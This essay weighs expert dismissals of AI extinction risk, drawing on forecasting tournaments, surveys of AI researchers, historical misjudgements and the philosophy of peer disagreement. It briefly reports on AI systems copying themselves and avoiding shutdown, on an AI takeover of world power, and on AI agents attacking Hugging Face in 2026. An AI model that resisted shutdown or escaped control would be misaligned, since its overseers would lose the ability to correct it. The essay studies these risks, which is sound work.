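Both groups thought powerful AI was likely by 2100. The skeptics gave a 90 percent chance, and the worried group 88 percent, that AI would by then outperform humans at more than 95 percent of economically relevant kinds of thinking. They disagreed about what would follow, including how long AI would take to go far beyond human abilities in every area and how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction. Some skeptics thought that killing every human would remain difficult even for a very advanced AI. They also expected society to respond better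 to the danger than the worried group did.

Much of the disagreement was about timing. The institute asked when AI would replace humans as the main force deciding what happens in the world, with at least as much power over humans as humans had over other species in 2023. The worried group's median answer was 2045, and the skeptics' was 2450. The groups gave fairly similar probabilities to a wider set of bad outcomes happening within the next thousand years, including extinction, the loss of half the population, and very low human well-being. The medians were 40 percent for the worried group and 30 percent for the skeptics.

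Quoting only the 0.12 percent figure therefore misrepresents what these skeptics think. Many called their own forecasts worryingly high, and one wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk." But if they are right, people may have centuries to work on the problem, and today's AI safety methods may be irrelevant by the time it becomes serious.

The institute found that this reflected different starting points, neither of which requires knowledge of the brain. The skeptics began from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, which makes the rapid extinction of humanity unlikely. The worried group began from what happened to other animals, especially large mammals, when humans arrived on most continents. The worried group was also more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps, which the skeptics doubted were much use for prediction.

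### Looking for a question that would settle it

The participants also looked for cruxes, meaning questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change people's minds about 2100. A good crux has to obey a simple rule. If *p* is someone's probability of catastrophe now and *c* is the probability that the crux event happens, then

p = c × P(catastrophe | event) + (1 − c) × P(catastrophe | no event).

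The institute gives the example of a worried participant who starts at 25 percent and thinks some event has a 20 percent chance. The participant's estimate would fall to 6.2 percent if the event happened and rise to 29.7 percent if it didn't. The weighted average is 0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7, or 25 percent, which matches the starting estimate, as it should. People who are sure the news will make them less worried should already be less worried.

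One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown without human help. The skeptics would become more worried if this happened, because they found the theoretical arguments unconvincing and wanted real-world demonstrations. The worried group would become less worried if it didn't, because AI would have improved for years without showing such abilities. Yet on average, learning the answer to even this question would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents only from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

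More familiar topics, such as AI's effect on the economy and progress in many of its abilities, made poor cruxes. This helps explain why the errors about MATH and the Olympiad didn't bring the two sides together. Researchers could usefully ask the 11 skeptics about the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which is closer to the kind of demonstration they wanted, although people could still stop those agents.

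Another informative crux for both groups was whether their peers would change their minds. The institute thinks people would most likely treat such a change as a sign of new information, though some might just be following their friends. In either case, a head count would overstate how independent the opinions in each group are.

### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts has surveyed many more people, without scoring their answers or having them debate each other. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, it surveyed researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, and 2,778 replied to the 2023 survey. Margaret Mitchell criticised the 2023 survey for leaving out the main conferences on AI and ethics.

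AI Impacts asked AI researchers when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast gave a 50 percent chance by 2060 in the 2022 survey and by 2047 in the 2023 survey. It moved 13 years earlier in about one year, during which ChatGPT came out. Whether the 2022 forecast was much too late or the researchers overreacted in 2023, they do not seem to have known the date with any precision.

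The wording of the question made an even larger difference. Other respondents in the 2023 survey estimated when machines could take over every occupation, and their combined forecast didn't reach 50 percent until 2116, 69 years later than the forecast for every task. A machine that can do every task should be able to do every job, so the gap is hard to explain.

The answers about danger were also inconsistent. When AI Impacts asked about the chance that future AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, the median answer was 5 percent. When it asked a different group about the chance of this happening specifically because people couldn't control advanced AI, the median was 10 percent, even though the narrower event can't be more likely than the broader one. Depending on the wording, between 38 and 51 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent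 chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. These answers are weak evidence about the size of the risk, but good evidence that such worries are common among people who publish on AI. They are also good evidence that Ng's quiet majority is smaller than he suggested, unless the people who didn't reply were much less worried.

Results may differ between two surveys because researchers changed their minds, or only because different researchers replied. Surveying the same panel of people repeatedly can distinguish these explanations, and in 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute said it would soon start such a panel to track experts' predictions of AI progress.

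None of these studies reports results for neuroscientists as a group. AI Impacts chose participants for their papers on AI, and the tournament grouped its experts by the kind of catastrophe they studied. Zador and Hawkins have no score from any of the studies. It would be wrong to judge them by the superforecasters' mistakes about mathematics tests, or to credit them with the superforecasters' reputation because both groups think extinction is unlikely.

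### Underestimating AI and underestimating the danger

AI-risk researchers sometimes treat errors about capability as if they were errors about risk, reasoning that people who didn't foresee the progress won't foresee the catastrophe either. This has some merit, because an AI can't take over unless it becomes capable, so anyone who raises their estimate of AI capability should usually raise their estimate of takeover risk too.

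After the tournament ended, the institute asked participants to suppose that AGI had arrived by 2070, meaning cheap AI that could fully replace human labour or transform the world to a similar degree. On that assumption, the superforecasters who answered gave a median probability of 1 percent for extinction by 2100. Their earlier median for extinction caused by AI, without the assumption, was 0.225 percent. The corresponding medians for experts were 6 percent and 2 percent. The two sets of answers aren't perfectly comparable, because the later question asked about extinction in general and defined it less exactly.

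If these figures are taken at face value, a superforecaster who became certain of AGI by 2070 and changed no other view would more than quadruple their estimate of the risk, but that estimate would still be only half of what the experts gave without assuming AGI. The experts' estimate was about nine times the superforecasters' without the assumption and six times with it. Most of the disagreement would therefore remain even if the superforecasters accepted that they had been completely wrong about timing.

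Errors about capability can also make an estimate of risk too high or too low. Faster progress leaves less time to learn how to control AI. But it may also frighten governments and companies into acting, and three of the worried participants in the 2023 study thought this had begun to happen. Someone who didn't foresee the progress probably didn't foresee this response either.

The mistakes count most directly against skeptics whose confidence rested on AI staying weak. If someone wasn't worried in 2022 because they thought machines were decades away from doing advanced mathematics, that reason no longer holds. Hawkins expected human-level machines within twenty years, but he wasn't worried, mainly because he thought they would have no motives of their own. A gold medal at the Olympiad isn't evidence for or against that view.

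More of the tournament's questions will be settled in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom has affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance and the experts 9 percent. If he has, the result will favour the experts by nine to one on when AGI arrives, and the institute can then check whether the people who were right about this were also more worried about extinction.

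## Past warnings that experts dismissed, rightly and wrongly

Forecasting tournaments are too recent to show how experts handle dangers that take decades to arrive. People who argue about whether to trust experts therefore turn to history, where some experts dismissed real dangers and others correctly dismissed false ones. A layperson who hears a dismissal today doesn't know whether it will prove right, but can examine the reasons for it, so the reasons experts gave in past cases are more useful than the outcomes.

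### Rutherford's moonshine

On 11 September 1933, Ernest Rutherford told the British Association for the Advancement of Science that anyone who expected useful power from atoms was talking "moonshine". Rutherford had discovered the atomic nucleus, and *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986) calls him the world's leading nuclear physicist. Less than twelve years later, atomic bombs destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

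Ernest Rutherford was dismissing a hope of cheap energy, but warnings about atomic weapons depended on the same physics. His former colleague Frederick Soddy had written in 1903 that the earth was "a storehouse stuffed with explosives", possibly waiting for a detonator.

Rutherford relied on a calculation. Two physicists in his laboratory had split lithium nuclei by firing protons at them. Each split released about 17 million electronvolts, a unit of energy for particles, but only about one proton in 100 million hit a nucleus. If each proton carried one million electronvolts, the machine used about 10¹⁴ electronvolts per split, roughly six million times the energy released.

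The calculation was sound, but it ruled out only one method. In the version that Badash and colleagues quote, Rutherford limited his claim to "the means at present at our disposal" and to present knowledge. The Otago Daily Times' *Splitting of the Atom* (1933) dropped those limits, telling readers in his native New Zealand that experiments had proved the hopes to be moonshine, under the heading "A theory exploded".

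The remark bothered Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Berlin that year. He took Rutherford a scheme that used charged particles, and later said that Rutherford had thrown him out of his office. Rutherford was right that the scheme wouldn't work, because it was hopelessly inefficient. But Szilard then thought of using neutrons, which nuclei don't repel because they have no charge. If some element gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, the number of reactions would double at each step. The eightieth doubling alone would involve 2⁸⁰ nuclei, about as many as half a kilogram of uranium contains. Rutherford's arithmetic wouldn't apply, because the reaction would produce the neutrons needed to keep it going.

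Szilard patented the idea of a nuclear chain reaction in 1934 and assigned the patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret, but he didn't know which element would sustain one. He guessed beryllium, which doesn't work. By the end of 1938, after indium had failed too, he had almost given up, and he asked the Admiralty to withdraw the patent. A month later he learned that German chemists had split uranium, and he cabled London to disregard his letter.

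Most eminent physicists had agreed with Rutherford. Niels Bohr said in 1936 that the more physicists learned about nuclear reactions, the more remote the goal of using atomic energy seemed. Lev Landau, a Soviet theorist, was more careful in 1934, saying that atomic energy looked like fiction with charged particles, but that one neutron reaction that released more neutrons would be enough. The later discovery of such a reaction proved Rutherford wrong.

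Rutherford may not have fully believed his own dismissal. Around 1930 he had told a senior defence official that nuclear experiments might someday matter to the country. *Advent calendar #23* (2011), a post on the physics blog Backreaction, describes the historian John Jenkin's argument that Rutherford foresaw a terrible weapon and deliberately played down the prospect to delay it. Badash and colleagues think he was probably irritated by wild speculation. If Jenkin is right, the public had no way to tell that the expert reassuring them was privately worried.

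### Airborne COVID-19

On 28 March 2020, the World Health Organization (WHO) declared that the virus behind COVID-19 was not airborne, except during certain medical procedures, and that it was misinformation to say otherwise. This contradicted specialists in aerosols, the tiny particles that can float in air for hours.

Jimenez, Marr and colleagues (2022), in *What were the historical reasons for the resistance to recognizing airborne transmission*, trace the mistake to Charles Chapin, an American health official who wanted to dispel the old belief that diseases drifted through foul air. In 1910 he argued that they spread by touch and by large droplets that soon fall to the ground, and that airborne spread was most unlikely. For about fifty years, health officials thought airborne transmission was of little or no importance in any major respiratory disease. Researchers showed in 1962 that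 tuberculosis was airborne, but the profession then accepted only a few other diseases as airborne, those that clearly infected people in different rooms.

But people near a patient are most at risk under either theory, because aerosols are also thickest close to the person breathing them out. Infections at close range therefore couldn't show that droplets were responsible. Health officials took these infections as support for the droplet theory because they already believed it.

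The WHO was slow to acknowledge that COVID is airborne. It first said that airborne spread was possible but unlikely, began promoting ventilation in November 2020, and stated plainly on one web page in December 2021 that airborne transmission was important. *Why the WHO took two years to say COVID is airborne* (Nogrady, 2024) says that early advice therefore focused on cleaning surfaces, washing hands and keeping a distance, and neglected masks and ventilation. Soumya Swaminathan, the WHO's former chief scientist, said in 2022 that the evidence had justified announcing airborne transmission earlier.

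Several of Jimenez's co-authors had argued for airborne transmission during the dispute, so they were explaining why their opponents had been wrong. But a British public inquiry also criticised early infection control for assuming that the virus spread by physical contact, according to The Irish Times' *UK’s NHS ‘teetered on brink of collapse’ during Covid pandemic, inquiry finds* (2026).

In Victorian London, the experts made the opposite mistake. John Snow, a doctor who worked on anaesthesia and knew how gases behave, saw that cholera wasn't spreading like a gas and blamed the water. Health officials insisted that it spread through the air. They had also built sewers that emptied into the Thames, where much of London got its drinking water, so accepting that Snow was right would have meant admitting they had helped to spread the disease.

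### The Large Hadron Collider and grey goo

Before the Large Hadron Collider opened near Geneva in 2008, some people feared that its collisions would create microscopic black holes that would swallow the earth. Two critics sued in Hawaii to stop it. CERN, the laboratory that built the collider, asked a group of physicists to assess the danger, and they reported that there was none.

They pointed out that cosmic rays, particles from space, have been striking the earth for billions of years with energies equal to or higher than the collider's. By their estimate, the equivalent of the collider's whole programme has already happened on earth at least 100,000 times. Their argument didn't rely on the fact that nobody knew how to make such a black hole.

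This argument had one gap. A black hole made by a cosmic ray would pass straight through the earth, but the collider's beams meet head-on, so a black hole made there might move slowly enough to stay. The physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano closed the gap by considering white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop even the fast black holes. Astronomers see very old stars of these kinds, so either such black holes don't form or they grow too slowly to matter.

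The survival of old white dwarfs is also better evidence than the survival of the earth, because people on a surviving earth could have noticed if those stars were missing. Nobody could have observed that the earth had been destroyed, so its survival is weaker evidence than it appears.

Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg later pointed out that an argument for a tiny risk may itself contain a mistake. Suppose an argument puts the risk at one in a billion. If there is a one in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and the risk in that case would be one in 1,000, then the total risk is 0.999 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.001 × 0.001, or about one in a million. That is a thousand times the stated figure. This is a reason to want several independent arguments, and to be wary of anyone who offers a tiny probability based on only one.

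The fear of self-replicating nanotechnology was less clearly resolved. In his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, the engineer Eric Drexler imagined machines that build things atom by atom, including copies of themselves. If they escaped and fed on living things, they might turn the biosphere into "grey goo". The computer scientist Bill Joy popularized the idea in 2000. The following year Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, replied that such machines couldn't work because their fingers would be too fat to handle single atoms in so small a space, and the atoms would stick to them.

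Drexler answered that cells build complicated molecules without fingers. He had a point, and bacteria copy themselves, so no law of nature forbids a tiny self-replicating machine. The scare faded mostly because nobody built one or came close. In 2004 Drexler co-wrote a paper explaining that factories using nanotechnology wouldn't need machines that could replicate in the wild. Smalley has been right for a quarter of a century, but his argument had flaws, and a new discovery could still prove him wrong, as happened to Rutherford.

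### Dreyfus and the optimists of the 1960s

Early in AI's history, experts made the bold predictions and an outsider doubted them. Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two of the field's founders, predicted in 1958 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do.

That same year the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus wrote a report for the RAND Corporation called *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*. He argued that early successes on simple problems didn't show that researchers were on the way to human intelligence, any more than climbing a tree shows progress toward the moon. He thought people rely on a sense of what matters in a situation, which programmers couldn't write down as rules.

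Dreyfus was much nearer the truth about timing. A computer didn't beat the world chess champion until 1997, and by 1985 machines could do only a small part of human work. On Ballantyne's account, Dreyfus was trespassing because he wasn't a computer scientist, but anyone who had discounted him for that would have made worse forecasts. The case also favours the skeptical neuroscientists more directly, because Dreyfus, like Zador, thought intelligence depends on having a body.

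But Dreyfus was wrong about a good deal. His argument gave good forecasts over twenty years but bad ones over sixty. He mocked the weak chess programs of the time, and one beat him in 1967. He doubted that a machine could master chess by counting out moves, which is largely how Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997. He also thought that ordinary language was out of reach for a digital computer without a body or a human way of life, yet language models now converse fluently without either. These models learn from examples instead of following hand-written rules, so his criticism of rule-based programs has held up better than his conclusions about computers.

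### Yudkowsky's fire alarm

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first AI-risk researchers, uses historical mistakes to argue that experts will not give clear notice before AGI arrives. His essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) begins with an experiment in which smoke filled a room while students completed a questionnaire. Students reacted 75 percent of the time when alone, but only 10 percent of the time when sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke. Yudkowsky thinks a fire alarm works mainly by making it socially safe to leave. He expects no equivalent for AGI, because people will always be able to dispute the signs that it is near.

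Yudkowsky's examples come from people who were best placed to know. Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and helped achieve it two years later. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90 percent confident that a uranium chain reaction was impossible, and three years later he produced one. Yudkowsky reads Rutherford's remark as a complaint from someone who knew how hard it was to split atoms with the tools of 1933.

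Yudkowsky argues that not knowing how to do something feels much the same fifty years before somebody does it as two years before. An expert is about as likely to say "decades away" in either case, so a layperson learns almost nothing from hearing it. He grants that such forecasts are sometimes right, since people also said flight was decades away when it really was.

That is a claim about how often experts say this at different distances from success, and three famous mistakes can't establish it. The history of fission partly contradicts it. The night John Dunning's team at Columbia confirmed that uranium splits, in January 1939, he wrote in his notebook, "Here is real atomic energy!" In California, Robert Oppenheimer first "proved" that fission was impossible, but he saw the evidence a few hours later and was soon talking about bombs. These physicists changed their minds quickly once the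 obstacle was gone. But Badash and colleagues also conclude that nuclear physicists in 1939 generally thought a weapon was so distant that the next generation would have to build it, which is the kind of mistake Yudkowsky describes.

His argument is strongest against experts who say they can't see how anyone would do something. It doesn't work against the collider physicists, who reasoned differently. It is also about when a technology will arrive, and an expert could be very bad at predicting that and still be right that the technology will be safe.

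### Shermer's zero percent

Michael Shermer, the publisher of Skeptic magazine, drew the opposite lesson from history in the same year. In Scientific American's *Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Threat—Yet*, he cited the "zero percent historical success rate of apocalyptic predictions" and AI's gradual progress as reasons to think people have plenty of time to build safeguards. He also argued that a takeover requires a long series of conditions to be met, and that a machine that wanted anything would have emotions and could therefore be punished.

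He gave no count of the predictions and no source for the figure. The figure would be zero in any case, because nobody survives to record a correct prediction of human extinction. People in a very dangerous world and people in a safe one would both find that every past prediction of extinction had failed.

Shermer could reply that this excuses only predictions of total extinction. If prophets of doom were often roughly right, we should have survivors' accounts of many disasters that killed a large part of humanity in the way somebody had predicted. This is a fair point, and it makes the long record of failed prophecies some evidence against new ones. But many of those prophecies came from religious leaders who had calculated a date from scripture, and their failures are weak evidence against a warning from people who have studied a particular technology.

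A record in which every warning failed also doesn't rule out a small risk. Suppose people had issued 100 independent warnings, each with a 3 percent chance of coming true, and someone would have survived to record the result either way. The probability that all 100 would fail is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. A record of 100 failures therefore makes a chance much above 3 percent unlikely, but it doesn't confidently rule out 3 percent, which was the AI experts' median estimate of the risk of extinction in the 2022 tournament.

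### A thousand invented warnings

Yudkowsky and Shermer each count one kind of case. To learn how reliable an expert's dismissal is, someone would have to count four kinds: real dangers that experts dismissed, real dangers they took seriously, false alarms they dismissed, and false alarms they took seriously. The numbers below are invented.

| | Experts dismissed it | Experts took it seriously | Total |
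|---|---|---|---|
| Real danger | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| False alarm | 855 | 95 | 950 |
| Total | 875 | 125 | 1,000 |

Five percent of the warnings were real. Experts dismissed 875 warnings, of which 20 were real, so a dismissed warning had a 2.3 percent chance of being real, compared with 24 percent for a warning they took seriously. The experts' opinions are clearly informative, even though 20 of their dismissals were serious mistakes.

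People would remember those 20 mistakes, including Rutherford's, but most of the 855 false alarms that experts correctly ignored would leave hardly any trace. Memorable errors are therefore not a representative sample of dismissals, and a reader who knows only about them will think experts are much worse at judging warnings than they are.

The book would look much the same if experts were useless. Suppose they dismissed 45 of the 50 real dangers, the same 90 percent as for the false alarms. Then 45 of the 900 dismissed warnings would be real, or 5 percent, which is the same probability the layperson assigned before asking the experts. Yudkowsky thinks roughly this happens with timing. Finding twenty or even forty famous mistakes doesn't show whether experts' dismissals are informative, because nobody knows how many real dangers experts caught.

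To replace the invented numbers with real ones, researchers would need a list of warnings chosen without regard to how they turned out, such as every warning about a new technology in certain newspapers and journals over fifty years. They would then record what experts in the relevant fields said at the time, and have someone who hadn't seen those opinions judge whether the danger was real. Warnings that people heeded would be especially hard to judge. In 1974, chemists warned that certain gases would destroy the ozone layer. Governments restricted the gases and the worst never happened, so someone who looked only at the outcome might call the warning a false alarm.

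Existing collections cover parts of the table. The European Environment Agency's two volumes of *Late lessons from early warnings* describe many hazards, such as asbestos, that people ignored for too long, but the editors chose most of the cases because the warnings had been right. In one chapter, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner examined 88 cases that critics had called false alarms and judged that only four clearly were. This helps correct the idea that most warnings are nonsense, but the cases were mainly about health and the environment, and many had been serious enough to lead to regulation. Neither set of cases provides all four numbers in the table, and neither Yudkowsky nor Shermer cites a count that does.

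### Reasons that ruled the harm out

Even without a count of how often experts were right to dismiss warnings, a layperson can ask what kind of reason an expert has for dismissing one. The collider physicists had grounds to rule out the harm, whatever new particles the machine might produce. Rutherford could rule out one way of releasing atomic energy, but he and his colleagues did not know of any others. The WHO hadn't ruled out airborne spread, but treated the lack of accepted proof of it as proof that it wasn't happening.

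Not knowing how something could happen is often a good reason to doubt it, because most imagined technologies never work. That doubt has been justified for grey goo so far. But this reason can suddenly stop applying, as it did for physicists when they learned of nuclear fission in January 1939, and an expert who relies on it may have no warning.

Arguments that seem to rule out a harm can fail too. Rutherford once reassured a friend that if atoms could be made to disintegrate, "it should have happened long ago on this ancient planet". Otto Frisch, who helped to explain fission, at first thought a chain reaction was impossible because uranium deposits still existed. Both arguments closely resemble the one about cosmic rays. But Fermi stacked uranium with graphite purer than anyone had made before, an arrangement not found in the ground. In 1972, scientists discovered that natural chain reactions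 had taken place nearly two billion years ago in what is now Gabon, without exploding. The collider argument was better because cosmic rays produce much the same collisions as the collider, and because physicists had looked for the differences and addressed them.

So a layperson should check whether the expert has ruled out the harm people fear, including harm from something that somebody might build on purpose. Zador and LeCun's argument from evolution is weak by this test, because Russell's coffee robot needs no survival instinct, much as Szilard's chain reaction needed no accelerator. A skeptic who can't rule out the harm can still say which discovery would change the answer, as Landau did, and as Richards did in 2022 about the limits of existing methods.

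## How far an expert's dismissal should change a probability

A layperson who has looked at an expert's reasons still has to decide how much less worried to be. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the danger from advanced AI is real, meaning that AI will lead to a disaster unless people do more to prevent one. A neuroscientist then dismisses the danger. The probability should fall if neuroscientists are more likely to dismiss the danger when it isn't real than when it is. Nobody has measured how much more likely, so the inputs to the calculation below are illustrative.

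Suppose experts like this one would dismiss the danger 60 percent of the time if it were real and 80 percent of the time if it were not. In 1,000 situations that look the same to the layperson, the expert would dismiss 60 of the 100 real dangers and 720 of the 900 false alarms. Of those 780 dismissals, 60, or 7.7 percent, would be mistaken.

The likelihood ratio, here 0.6 / 0.8 or 0.75, gives the same answer with less arithmetic. A probability of 10 percent equals odds of 1 to 9. Multiplying by the ratio gives odds of 0.75 to 9, which is a probability of 0.75 / 9.75, or 7.7 percent again. The fall is small because this expert would probably have dismissed a real danger too.

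The same expert would warn of the danger 40 percent of the time if it were real and 20 percent of the time if it were not. A warning therefore has a ratio of 2 and would raise the probability from 10 to about 18 percent. Warnings change the probability more than dismissals do in this example because they are rarer.

### Ten dismissals

If ten such experts dismiss the danger independently, their dismissals together are very strong evidence, even though each one is weak. The layperson can multiply the odds by 0.75 ten times, which is the same as multiplying them by about 0.056. The odds become 0.056 to 9, a probability of about 0.6 percent.

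But experts who trained together, read the same books or wrote papers together aren't independent. A common way to allow for this is to work out how many independent opinions the group is worth:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r),

where n is the number of experts and r is the correlation between any two of their opinions, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they are always the same. Ten opinions with a correlation of 0.5 count as 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.5), or about 1.8. Raising 0.75 to the power of 1.8 gives 0.59, so the probability falls to about 6.2 percent instead of 0.6. More experts would hardly help. A thousand of them with the same correlation would count as just under two, and the probability would still be 5.9 percent.

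The formula is an approximation because it comes from averaging measurements that share some of their error, and opinions for or against a claim can combine differently. Suppose that half the time all ten experts repeat one shared opinion, and otherwise each decides independently. Any two opinions still have a correlation of 0.5, but ten dismissals have a ratio of about 0.67, and the probability falls only to 6.9 percent. The difference between 6.2 and 6.9 percent is unimportant because nobody knows the correlation among neuroscientists, but it does matter that both figures are far above 0.6 percent.

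The layperson also needs to know about the experts who disagree with the dismissals. If seven of ten independent experts dismiss the danger and three warn of it, the combined ratio is 0.75⁷ × 2³, or 1.07, and the probability rises slightly, to 10.6 percent. Someone who had read only the seven dismissals would have reached 1.5 percent. A layperson who knows of Zador and Hawkins but not of Hassabis and Hoel could make this mistake.

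### The inputs on which the three views differ

People can accept this arithmetic whether they would give neuroscientists' doubts weight, discount them, or trust neither group's credentials. They disagree about the inputs. The table gives one invented set of inputs for each view, starting from a probability of 10 percent.

| View | Experts dismiss a real danger | Experts dismiss a false alarm | Likelihood ratio | After one dismissal | After ten, with a correlation of 0.5 |
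|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give the doubts weight | 30% | 80% | 0.375 | 4.0% | 1.8% |
| Discount them | 76% | 80% | 0.95 | 9.5% | 9.2% |
| Trust neither group on credentials | 80% | 80% | 1 | 10% | 10% |

People who think that studying brains helps someone notice real dangers from AI will expect neuroscientists to dismiss few of them, while people who think the danger lies mostly outside neuroscience will expect neuroscientists to dismiss real dangers nearly as often as false ones. A complete count of past warnings, if anyone made one, would show what percentage of each kind neuroscientists dismissed.

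People who trust neither group should also question the 10 percent. If it came from the opinions of AI-risk researchers, it relies on credentials as much as the dismissal does. A person's starting probability often affects their final one more than the expert's dismissal does. With a likelihood ratio of 0.75, one dismissal moves a person who starts at 30 percent to 24 percent, and a person who starts at 2 percent to 1.5 percent. It would take about seven independent dismissals of this strength to lower someone's probability of extinction from the AI experts' median in the 2022 tournament to the superforecasters' median.

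### When the expert gives a reason

Most of the skeptical neuroscientists gave reasons as well as a verdict. A layperson who has examined a reason can't also count the opinion at full strength. The combined likelihood ratio is the ratio for the argument multiplied by the ratio for the opinion *given* the argument, and this second ratio covers only what the argument left out.

Suppose a layperson follows Zador and LeCun's argument from evolution and decides that it has no bearing on Russell's coffee robot. The argument then has a likelihood ratio of 1. If their dismissal rested only on this argument, their opinion has a ratio of 1 too, and the probability stays at 10 percent. If Zador was also relying on a feel for how learning systems behave that he couldn't put into a short essay, his opinion is further evidence. A ratio of 0.95 for that evidence would lower the probability to 9.5 percent.

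A good argument can change the probability far more than an opinion can. If a neuroscientist gave a reason that the layperson judged five times as likely to hold up if there were no danger as if there were, the probability would fall from 10 percent to 2.2 percent. Ten colleagues who accepted the same reason would add little beyond some assurance that it had no hidden mistake. That assurance is useful because few laypeople can check every premise. Readers of the 2019 essay, for example, had to trust its description of how orangutans live.

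A dismissal backed by a weak reason may be less persuasive than one given without any reason. Experts who know of a decisive objection usually mention it, so if an expert has plenty of room to explain and offers only a poor argument, they probably don't have a better one. This inference is weaker for a short magazine piece than for a book like Hawkins's.

### Giving an equal's opinion equal weight

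Philosophers have mostly studied a simpler kind of disagreement, between epistemic peers, who have the same evidence and are equally good at judging it. In *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007), Elga argues that if you disagree with a peer, you should consider the two of you equally likely to be right. David Christensen has also defended this position, called the equal weight view.

In Elga's main argument, you and a friend watch a series of horse races and sometimes disagree about which horse won. Suppose you could reasonably be 70 percent confident of being right whenever you disagreed. After enough disagreements, you would be nearly certain that you were the better judge, without ever being told the result of a race. Elga considers this absurd, even if you really are the better judge.

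The view sometimes lets you keep your own answer. In an example of Christensen's, you and a friend both work out what each person owes for a modest dinner. You get $28 and your friend gets $280. Elga asks what you would have expected before doing the sum. You would probably have expected to be right whenever your friend's answer struck you as insane, so you can stick with $28. But if your friend finds your answer just as insane, and each of you has sometimes been right in such disputes, you should think you are as likely to be wrong as right.

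Elga answers the objection that people would have to give up their opinions on every controversial subject, because someone equally clever always disagrees. He replies that people rarely regard their opponents on such subjects as peers. In his example, two friends, Ann and Beth, disagree about abortion and also about souls, rights and the care of dying infants. Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of these related questions, so even if Ann sets aside her own reasoning about abortion, she has grounds to expect Beth to be wrong about it.

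Byrnes and Richards are in a similar position. They disagree about specialisation, what an AGI would be and whether machines could do research, so each can reasonably doubt the other's judgment on extinction. Elga's reply lets them both keep their opinions, but it doesn't help a layperson who has no view on these related questions.

Elga's account of deferring to someone better informed is more useful to that layperson. In his example, you rely on a weather forecaster who gives a 5 percent chance of rain, but she doesn't know that you have been secretly seeding the clouds. You shouldn't adopt her 5 percent. You should adopt the probability she would give if she knew. Formally,

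P(H | the adviser has probabilities P′) = P′(H | X),

where H is the claim and X is whatever you know that the adviser doesn't. Elga thinks such complete deference is rarely justified, since anyone would stop trusting a forecaster who predicted a rain of eggplants. But his correction also makes sense for partial deference. When LeCun and Zador wrote in 2019, they couldn't know what hundreds of AI agents would do to Hugging Face in 2026. A reader who respects their judgment should ask what they would have concluded with that information, and should give their old verdict less weight if the answer isn't clear.

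Another problem with the equal weight view is that it applies to itself. Weatherson points out that many able philosophers reject it, so anyone who accepts it would seem to have to give it up, at least in part. Elga (2010), in *How to disagree about how to disagree*, concedes that views of this kind can be incoherent when applied to disputes about how to respond to disagreement. He recommends giving ground on many other subjects but holding firm on that one.

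Turning "equal weight" into arithmetic is also hard. Jehle and Fitelson, in *What Is the “Equal Weight View”?*, show that the most obvious ways of doing so conflict with the ordinary rules of probability. The simplest is to average your probability with the other person's, but the result then depends on whom you meet first. If you start at 10 percent and average with someone at 1 percent and then with someone at 20 percent, you end at 12.75 percent. In the opposite order, you end at 8 percent. Wilson, in *Disagreement, Equal Weight and Commutativity*, finds that the order of updating is also a problem for Elga's more careful version. Multiplying likelihood ratios avoids this problem because the order doesn't change the product, but someone must first estimate the ratios.

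### Kelly's total evidence view

Kelly (2011) objects in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence* that the equal weight view makes the original evidence irrelevant. Suppose two peers study the same evidence, which supports a probability of 0.2. The first reads it correctly and says 0.2, while the second badly overestimates the probability and says 0.8. Under the equal weight view, both should move to 0.5. Kelly agrees that the second peer should come down and thinks the first may have to go up a little, but he finds it implausible that they should move equally far.

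Kelly also describes two peers who both misjudge the evidence. It supports 0.3, but one says 0.7 and the other 0.9, so they settle on the midpoint, 0.8. The equal weight view makes 0.8 the reasonable thing for them to believe, simply because they both misread the evidence in the same direction. Kelly thinks a reasonable belief can't be that easy to come by. On his alternative, the total evidence view, what people should believe depends on both the original evidence and the opinions.

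On this view, if Russell's coffee argument is sound, a list of eminent people who dislike it can't cancel it. The main difficulty is that someone who misread the evidence usually feels just as sure as someone who read it correctly. Elga meant his horse-race example to show this, because comparing your verdicts with your friend's gives you no sign of which of you did better. Cohen, in *A Defense of the (Almost) Equal Weight View*, calls Kelly's challenge ingenious but still thinks that equal weight, or something close to it, has to be right.

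The two views differ less for a layperson than for an expert. Kelly accepts that if you know nothing about a question except what your peers believe, you should give each of their opinions equal weight. Someone who can't follow any of the arguments about AI is nearly in that situation. On Kelly's view, the more of the arguments a person can follow, the more those arguments should count.

### Modesty and its critics

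Gregory Lewis's *In defence of epistemic modesty* (2017) goes further than Elga, arguing that you should almost always base your belief on the balance of opinion among your peers and superiors, and give your own conviction no more weight than any other peer's.

Lewis imagines two peers, Adam and Beatrice, who disagree about whether a tree is an oak. Adam gives a probability of 0.8 and Beatrice 0.4. An outsider who knows nothing about the tree should settle on 0.6, since he has no reason to favour either of them. Lewis thinks Adam and Beatrice should do the same. Adam shouldn't give his own view extra weight because he finds the shape of the leaves very convincing, since he already used the leaves to reach 0.8 and would be counting them twice. When one person knows far more than the other, splitting the difference gives the less informed view too much weight. Lewis compares that view to a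 sundial, which adds practically nothing if you have access to an atomic clock.

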